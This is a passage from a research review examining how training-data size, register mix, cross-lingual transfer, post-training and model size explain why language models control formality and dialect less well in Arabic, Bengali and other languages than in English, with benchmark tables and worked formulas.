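The languages compared also differ in ways other than corpus size. The Spanish cues were much easier to tell apart than the English ones, which alone could have reversed the order. The two languages with the least text, Arabic and Bengali, also have some of the clearest markers of casualness. Neither corpus is tiny. XGLM's 11 GiB of Bengali amounts to hundreds of millions of words, which may be enough for a model to learn the difference between a microblog and a news report.

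Comparing the two models within one language removes the differences in cues and annotators. XGLM's corpus had more than seven times as much English as BLOOM's, but the two models' control differences in English were nearly equal. XGLM's corpus also had more than twice as much Spanish, but BLOOM's control difference in Spanish was 18 points higher. French was the only language in which the model with clearly more text also had clearly better control.

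Too little training text can stop a model from writing a language properly, as happened with the small models that struggled with Javanese. Average scores on instruction benchmarks also fall from Spanish to Arabic to Bengali. But the 2023 experiment provides no evidence that more text improves a model's control over style once it can write the language.

### How languages help and hinder one another

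A model can also learn about one language from text in another, so the size of a language's own corpus is an incomplete measure of the data that helps the model learn it. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimates these effects from 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The experiments measured loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen.

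They estimate how much useful text a model has for a language by adding up contributions from several sources:

effective data = own text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + … + τ_other × all remaining text

Each τ is the value of a token in another language compared with one in the target language. If a model is trained on 10 billion tokens of Bengali and 50 billion of Hindi, and τ for Hindi is 0.1, the Hindi text is worth another 5 billion tokens of Bengali.

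Text also loses value when a model reads it repeatedly. If a corpus has U tokens of unique text and the model reads D tokens in total, including repeats, Longpre and colleagues estimate its value as:

value = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses value. XGLM's developers repeated their 11 GiB of Bengali until it made up about 50 GiB. If λ were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 50 GiB would be worth about 30 GiB of new text. Repetition would therefore narrow the gap between Bengali and Arabic, but would not supply any register missing from the original 11 GiB.

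To measure transfer between two languages, the researchers trained models on an equal mixture of both. They compared the number of tokens such a model needed with the 42 billion tokens on which another model had trained in the target language alone:

transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed to reach the same loss) / 42 billion

If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the score is 0, because the other language neither helped nor hindered. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the others.

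Language pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. The negative averages mean that a typical partner language slowed learning, but less so if it used the same script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Arabic and Bengali don't use the Latin alphabet, so they probably benefit less from these data-rich languages than French and Spanish do.

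Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with this formula:

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the amount of text per language. The other symbols are constants the researchers fitted to their results. The exponent 0.11 means that adding languages uses up some capacity, while −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own. A developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without raising the loss needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language.

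By the same formula, a model would need to be only about 11% larger to cover BLOOM's 46 languages instead of XGLM's 30. Sharing capacity among more languages is therefore unlikely to explain why BLOOM trailed XGLM by 37 points in French.

Other work also suggests that the number of languages is not the main problem. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take as much extra space as going from 100 to 1,000. Quality still fell in the paper's experiments, and how much it fell depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to limited model capacity and to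 mixtures that give too much weight to languages with lower-quality text.

None of these results shows what happens to style. Loss averages over every token, and only one or two tokens in a Bengali sentence may depend on the choice between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*. A model could become much better at predicting Bengali news without improving its choice of pronoun. It also cannot learn this choice directly from English, which has a single "you". Transfer may help more with general casualness, which the experiments on models' internal activations suggest is partly shared between languages.

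### Which registers the text covers

Arabic provides the best evidence that the mix of registers matters. BLOOM and XGLM were trained on similar amounts of Arabic text, 70 and 64 GiB, but XGLM's came entirely from the web. BLOOM's also included news, books, subtitles and Wikipedia, and the largest part came from Masader, a catalogue of Arabic datasets in which Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) dominates.

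BLOOM leaned further towards MSA, both by default and after informal openings, as expected if the mix of sources matters. The models also differed in design and in the other languages they covered, so the sources may not fully explain the difference, but the amount of Arabic text is very unlikely to be the cause.

Lists of training sources predict the results less well in English and French. BLOOM's English text included academic papers and patents, and its French text included a large archive of scholarly documents, while XGLM again used only web text. BLOOM still wrote less formally than XGLM by default in both languages, though the differences could be chance. BLOOM's sources also included subtitles in both languages and forums in English, which may have made its writing less formal. A list that omits the amount of text from each source could explain either result.

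Automatic labels show how much of a language's web text belongs to each register. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of web text with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. A classifier labelled the register of each document in 104 of these languages. In Bengali, 77% of the documents are narrative, a category that covers news and blogs. In French, 32% are persuasive, a category that includes many sales descriptions, and 25% are narrative. In English, the largest group, at 33%, is descriptions of a thing or person. The published shares do not include Arabic or Spanish.

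So a model trained on this collection would see a much narrower range of Bengali than of French. The range can be even narrower in very small languages. Biblical websites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 of the collection's languages, and essentially all of the documents in Bemba, a language of Zambia. Ranking languages by corpus size therefore partly ranks them by variety too, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

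The mix also depends on how developers process the text. In the previous version of the collection, blogs and encyclopaedia articles were the most common specific types. After the researchers removed near-duplicates more thoroughly, news reports and sales descriptions took their place.

The labels contain many errors. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes that previous version, gives the classifier an average F1 score of 77% in the five languages used to train it and 66% in 11 others. F1 accounts for both missed and wrong labels, and a perfect score is 100%. Oepen and colleagues have since retrained the classifier, but it still labels many languages outside those 16. Human labels are more reliable, but *Beyond the English Web* (2021) has them only for English, Finnish, French and Swedish.

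Measuring dialect is harder still. When Oepen and colleagues ran a language identifier on individual segments of their Egyptian Arabic collection, it labelled 5% as Egyptian and 88% as just Arabic. Much of the collection may be Modern Standard Arabic, or the identifier may be unable to recognise Egyptian in short passages. Either problem would make it hard for a developer to find more dialect text.

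A model may also need more text to learn the dialects than to learn MSA. In the parallel dialogues of Al Kautsar and colleagues, the dialect versions are slightly shorter in total but contain 30,894 different words, compared with 22,116 in MSA. The dialects come from 13 countries and none has a standard spelling, so each form appears less often.

In Bengali, the dominance of narrative text only loosely fits the tendency to be too polite. News reports rarely address the reader, so they contain few examples of any word for "you". They might make a model less reliable with all three pronouns instead of pushing it towards *apni*. The narrative category also includes personal blogs, which can be quite casual. A better test would be to count the pronouns in a model's training text and check whether its errors follow the counts.

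Developers may also remove casual text because it appears to make models worse. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained English models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text from single registers and on mixtures of registers, using up to 100 billion tokens per model. One of the two best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinions, and the other added narrative text. When the researchers also included forum discussions and then transcribed speech, average benchmark scores fell significantly.

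The total amount of text was fixed, so adding conversation meant using less of the other registers. The benchmarks also tested knowledge and reasoning, such as school science and common sense, but not style. A developer who selected text by these scores would have a reason to leave out conversation without learning whether the model had become worse at casual writing. Researchers could check this by giving the same models matched formal and informal openings and calculating a control difference for each mixture.

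### Post-training examples

The claim about post-training is the hardest to test. The studies covered so far do not report what share of a model's post-training examples is in each language, so there is no post-training equivalent of the corpus table for XGLM and BLOOM. Comparisons of base and post-trained models do not settle it either, because the base models did better in the Arabic ones.

Some models read dialect much better than they write it, which is an indirect clue to how far training data explains the gap. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to write in dialect and also to choose which of three replies suited a dialogue culturally. The Arabic model Hala chose correctly 77.9% of the time in MSA and 73.3% in dialect, well above the 33% expected from guessing, but in the writing task it hardly ever matched the requested dialect.

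If Hala had seen too little dialect, it should also have been worse at reading it. Post-training may instead have taught it to answer in MSA regardless of the request. However, reading a dialect also requires less knowledge than writing it. About 39% of the different words in the dialect dialogues also appear in the MSA versions, so a model could understand much of a dialogue without being able to write the dialect. Comparing Hala with its base model on both tasks would be a more direct test.

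### Changing the data and measuring again

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing models or languages that differ in many ways. Fewer experiments change a model's training data and then test its style. One of the earliest of these included Bengali.

*Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (Krishna, Nathani and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that rewrite a sentence in another style. Such a system calculates the difference between two styles from three to ten examples of each, which can be in English, and applies that difference to a sentence in another language. In Hindi, 45.5% of the best existing system's outputs were exact copies of the input.

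The system scored 30.4 in Hindi and Bengali, but only 25.5 in Kannada, 23.7 in Gujarati and 22.8 in Telugu. An output counted towards the score only if it moved in the requested direction, kept the meaning and stayed in the same language. The system was trained on web text in all five languages, but its translation examples covered only Hindi and Bengali. Krishna and colleagues suspected that training on translation teaches a model to separate meaning from wording, which it must do to change the wording while keeping the meaning.

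They then replaced the translation examples with a larger collection covering 11 Indian languages. Results improved, especially in the languages that previously had no examples. This supports their explanation, although the improvement may have come partly from the collection's larger size. The automatic classifiers that judged formality were right only about 75% to 82% of the time. Still, the experiment shows that a model's control over style in a language can improve without more casual text or style labels in that language.

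Training text that pairs two styles can also help. In *Multilingual Text Style Transfer*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had linguists translate matched positive and negative restaurant reviews into eight Indian languages. A model trained on only 400 pairs per language could reverse a review's sentiment while largely preserving its content. The researchers did not test formality, which can require changes throughout a sentence.

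For Arabic, Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, changed the post-training data directly by further training the assistant version of ALLaM 7B on synthetic instructions with answers in Saudi dialect. The 5,466 pairs were split equally between Hijazi, from western Saudi Arabia, and Najdi, from the centre, and about 80% of them were used for training. He trained one version of the model with a label naming the dialect before each instruction, and another without the label.

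| Model | Outputs classified as Gulf Arabic | Average probability of MSA | Similarity between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ALLaM | 48.0% | 32.6% | 0.02 |
| Trained without dialect labels | 80.5% | 9.3% | 0.60 |
| Trained with dialect labels | 84.2% | 6.2% | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples, since the version without labels did nearly as well. A few thousand answers were therefore enough to change which variety the model usually wrote in. The original model must already have learned much of the dialect, or so little training could hardly have had this effect.

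The model's answers also became much more alike, which may be a drawback. The overlap between outputs, shown in the last column on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from almost nothing to 0.66, perhaps because the answers copied the habits of the artificial training examples. The test questions came from the same collection as those examples, so the results may be worse for questions that real users ask.

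The classifier also seems to overcount Gulf Arabic. It labelled 68% of the outputs of another Arabic model, AceGPT, as Gulf Arabic, but native Saudi speakers gave that model only 29% for correct dialect. They gave the better of the two trained versions 69%, so its advantage over AceGPT is real. The exact gain over the original ALLaM is uncertain because the speakers did not rate it.

Barmandah did not test whether the trained models could still write MSA on request. A model that had simply switched its default from MSA to Saudi Arabic would get the same scores, even if it now ignored requests for formal text.

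Adding dialect examples does not always help. Gemma's results were mixed after training on dialogues from 13 countries. Barmandah's examples covered two dialects of one country, which may be easier to learn. The two experiments also used different models and classifiers, so testing whether the number of dialects explains the difference would require training a single model on one dialect and then on several.

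## How far model size explains the gap

Larger models usually follow instructions better in every language, and the gap between languages usually shrinks over a wide range of sizes. But most of this evidence concerns format, translation or arithmetic. The 2023 experiment measured style directly at two model sizes and found no consistent effect of size. Models of the same size can also differ greatly.

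### A higher level and a smaller gap

Suppose a small model has a control difference of 60 points in English and 40 in Bengali, while a larger one has 85 and 60. The larger model controls style better in both languages, but the gap between the languages has grown from 20 points to 25. The gap can also shrink without either language improving, for instance if English falls to 45 and Bengali stays at 40.

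How much model size explains can also depend on how one measures the gap. If a larger model raises success from 90% to 95% in English and from 60% to 80% in Bengali, the gap halves from 30 points to 15. But failures have halved in both languages, so they are still four times as common in Bengali. English had only 10 points left to gain, which made a narrower gap in points very likely.

### The 2023 base models at two sizes

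The table gives control differences for both sizes of the models that Ersoy and colleagues tested.

| Language | XGLM 2.9B | XGLM 7.5B | BLOOM 3B | BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50.5 | 65.3 | 49.3 | 44.6 |
| Bengali | 79.8 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 65.9 |
| English | 28.0 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| French | −13.8 | 29.6 | 14.0 | −7.5 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| Highest minus lowest | 93.6 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 88.1 |

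The larger XGLM did better in Arabic and French but worse in the other three languages. The larger BLOOM improved noticeably only in Spanish. By the standard-error formula used earlier, XGLM's gain and BLOOM's loss in French are the only changes larger than chance would easily produce.

The change in the gap between the best and worst language also depends on French. The gap shrinks by 38 points in XGLM and grows by 31 in BLOOM. Without French, it would grow by 3 points in XGLM and 9 in BLOOM.

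Ersoy and colleagues conclude that a model's size does not indicate how well it preserves formality. BLOOM 3B, for example, kept formal openings formal more often than BLOOM 7.1B in every language except Spanish.

This comparison is unusually clean in one respect, because both sizes of each model were trained on the same text and neither had any post-training. But the larger versions have only about two and a half times as many parameters as the smaller ones, while BLOOM's largest version has 176 billion. The results therefore don't show how a much larger increase in size would affect the gap.

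### Forms of address in Bengali

On the Bengali address terms tested by Sijan and colleagues, Gemma 3 scored 55.0% at 12B and 73.4% at 27B. Llama 3 8B scored 46.2% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 63.2%, but the larger Llama model is also a later release. Size predicted scores poorly across families, since Gemma 3 27B scored higher than both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B (64.8%).

The same two Gemma models were also tested on IndicIFEval, which mainly covers format, length and keywords. The larger model scored only 2 points higher in Bengali (81.0% against 78.8%), compared with 18 points higher on address terms. Jayakumar and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark level off at around 12 to 14 billion parameters. Choice of address terms evidently kept improving beyond that size.

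The address test covers only one language, so it can show a higher level but not a smaller gap.

### Size on the instruction benchmarks

IndicIFEval allows both comparisons. The last column gives the gap between English and the average of all 14 South Asian languages.

| Model | English | Bengali | Gap to Bengali | Gap to all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.4 | 30.2 | 35.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.0 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 30.7 |
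| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 73.8 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 73.8 | 8.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 81.0 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 17.8 | 36.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6 | 34.9 | 42.7 | 50.7 |

In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, scores rose with model size and the gaps between English and other languages shrank. Gemma's gap between English and Bengali had almost stopped shrinking by 4B, while its average gap across all 14 languages kept narrowing, so some of the other languages seem to need a larger model. In Llama 3.2, the Bengali score nearly doubled between 1B and 3B, but the English score rose even more, so the gap widened.

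Whether Qwen3's gap between English and Bengali shrinks with model size depends on the measure. The smallest model failed 69.8% of the Bengali prompts and 34.6% of the English ones, and the largest failed 26.2% and 12.8%. The gap fell by 22 percentage points, but both models failed about twice as often in Bengali as in English.

Results on Marco-Bench-MIF are similarly mixed. From Gemma 2 9B to 27B, scores rose by 3 to 6 points in Arabic, Bengali, French and Spanish but by almost 7 in English, so the gap to English widened slightly in all four languages. From Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, a tenfold increase in size, the gap fell from 18 points to 8 in Arabic and from 17 to 10 in Bengali.

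Zeng and colleagues state that models with at least 70 billion parameters score 45 to 60 percentage points higher than 8B models. Their overall averages show smaller gaps within model families, with 19 points between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B and about 36 between Llama 8B and 70B, though the two Llama models again come from different releases.

### The same translation request in seven languages

*IFMTBench*, a translation benchmark from Tencent, tests whether the language of an instruction affects how well models follow it. It contains 7,344 translation tasks, each with its instruction written in Chinese, English, German, French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The source text and target language stay the same across these versions, so any difference in scores should come from how well the model understands the instruction.

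The instructions cover seven kinds of constraint: required glossary terms, background context, structured data, layout, code that must stay untranslated, code markers, and style. Automatic checks, with a model judge as a backup for glossary terms, give a pass (1) or a fail (0) on five of them. For style and use of context, the benchmark rescales a model judge's ratings from 0–5 to 0–1. The score for a task is:

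score = product of the pass/fail results × average of the style and context ratings

If a translation earns 4 out of 5 for style but lacks a required glossary term, it scores 0 × 0.8 = 0. A model can therefore lose all credit for good style because of an unrelated mistake.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for tasks with one constraint and with several. The range is the difference between the scores for the best and worst instruction languages, and the relative range is that difference divided by the average.

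| Model | One: average | One: range | One: relative | Several: average | Several: range | Several: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 41 | 11 | 27% | 7 | 4 | 54% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 55 | 7 | 13% | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73 | 4 | 5% | 57 | 4 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 4 | 5% | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82 | 4 | 5% | 79 | 3 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 3 | 3% | 85 | 1 | 1% |

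The paper concludes that the gap narrows sharply with size, noting that the relative range on single constraints falls from 26.9% for Qwen3.5 0.8B to 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within the Qwen family, however, nearly all the narrowing occurs below 4B, and the range stays at about 4 points from 4B to 27B.

Among the smallest models, the range across languages on tasks with several constraints grows from 4 points at 0.8B to 10 at 2B, but the relative range falls because the average more than triples. The 0.8B model looks even in points only because it fails almost everything in every language.

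Model size also affected instruction following more than translation quality. From Qwen3.5 0.8B to 27B, the single-constraint score doubled from 41 to 82, while an automatic quality score rose only from 70 to 83. So a small model can translate fairly fluently but still fail to follow many of the user's instructions.

These results are only indirect evidence about style, because the scores by instruction language combine all seven kinds of constraint. All seven languages also have plenty of training text. A Korean instruction to translate English into Spanish tests whether the model can read Korean, not whether it can write it in the right register.

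### An estimate from arithmetic

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how model size affects language gaps. It tested open post-trained models on matched school arithmetic word problems in 15 languages, including English, French, Arabic and Hindi but not Spanish or Bengali. It compared sizes within model families, which removes many differences between developers.

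They estimated the log-odds of a correct answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the chance of success. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a gap on this scale does not shrink merely because English is near 100%. With the other terms left out, their result is:

log-odds = constant + 1.77 × size + 0.77 × resources − 0.27 × size × resources

Model size and resources are measured on logarithmic scales, in standard deviations from the average. For a model of average size, one standard deviation more resources adds 0.77 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. For a model one standard deviation larger, the increase is 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6. For a model one standard deviation smaller, the multiplier is 2.8. The gap therefore narrows with size but remains substantial. The researchers estimate that a 32B model does about as well in Marathi as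 a 10B model does in English.

Model size did not noticeably reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs most from that of English. Language features explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages.

An arithmetic problem has the same answer in every language, but the rules of register differ, so model size may not affect style by the same amount as it affects arithmetic.

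### Models of the same size

Marco-Bench-MIF tested three Llama models released in 2024, each with 70 billion parameters. Comparing them helps check how much changes other than size can matter.

| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.6 | 32.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 61.9 | 79.0 |

The gap between English and Bengali fell from 49 points to 12 with no increase in model size. The Arabic score rose by nearly 30 points from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, but by only 8 points from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama 3.1. Comparing an old small model with a new large one therefore overstates the effect of size, because it includes improvements that have other causes.

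Post-training is one possible source of such improvements. In *IFMTBench*, Tencent's Hy-MT2 1.8B, which was post-trained for translation, scored 76.8 on single constraints, compared with 54.8 for Qwen3.5 2B and 75.6 for Qwen3.5 9B. Small models may also learn from larger ones. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3 1.7B nearly matched Aya Expanse 32B across the South Asian languages.

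Post-training can also do harm, and size does not protect all languages equally. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether base and post-trained models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 101 languages. They measured how much of the base model's ability above chance disappeared:

share lost = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

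In Hebrew, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.2% to 84.3%, losing 7.9 of its 42.2 points above chance, or about 19%. Between Gemma 3 1B and 27B, the average share lost fell from 23% to 7% in the languages with the most text and from 36% to 21% in those with the least, but the difference between the groups stayed at about 13 points.

Across families, TinyAya (3.35B) lost 1.4% and Gemma 4 31B lost 30.9%. Some of these losses may come from the test format, since the post-trained models received the sentences in a chat template and the base models received plain text. The sentences tested agreement in number, person and gender, so they don't directly test formality.

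If newer models also tend to be larger, a chart of scores against size will partly show the effect of release date. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, found that average translation scores rose across successive releases from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. The high-resource languages had little room to improve, but that does not explain all of the narrowing between the two groups, because the low-resource languages also closed more of their distance from a perfect score, about 27% compared with 17%.

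### The strongest models

Size comparisons rarely include the strongest commercial models, because their developers seldom publish parameter counts. On IndicIFEval, GPT-5 from August 2025 scored 6 points lower on average in the South Asian languages than in English, while GPT-5 mini, the cheaper version, scored 12 points lower. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference between the two gaps is due to size.

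*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared newer models' reading comprehension, rather than their writing, using the same passages in different languages. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored lower in English than some competitors, but their scores dropped less in other languages. The gap with English still tended to be wider for languages with fewer resources.

### Designing a cleaner test

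A clean test of size would compare models that differ only in their number of parameters, with the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and post-training. BLOOM's full range of model sizes would suit a test of base models. For assistants, researchers would also have to vary the post-training separately. Chen and Jumelet point out that isolating its effect requires applying different recipes to the same base model.

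The prompts need equal care, because a larger model cannot close a gap caused by a faulty translation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines how translation errors and evaluation details distort multilingual results. In its tests, GPT-5 appeared to lose 17.6% in French compared with English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.2%. French has plenty of training text, and the models did consistently badly in it but well in Russian, which suggests that the problem lies more in the test items than in the models.

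The test would also need far more outputs than the 2023 experiment had. A change in the gap between two languages depends on eight measured shares, because there are two languages, two cues and two model sizes. If each share comes from n outputs and is near 50%, the 95% margin for the change is about:

margin = 2 × √(8 × 0.25/n) = 2 × √(2/n)

If each share is estimated from 100 outputs, the margin of error is 28 points, so a study could miss even a large narrowing of the gap. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 800 outputs per share, or 6,400 in total for one pair of languages at two model sizes. Few studies could pay people to label that many, so most would need a model judge.
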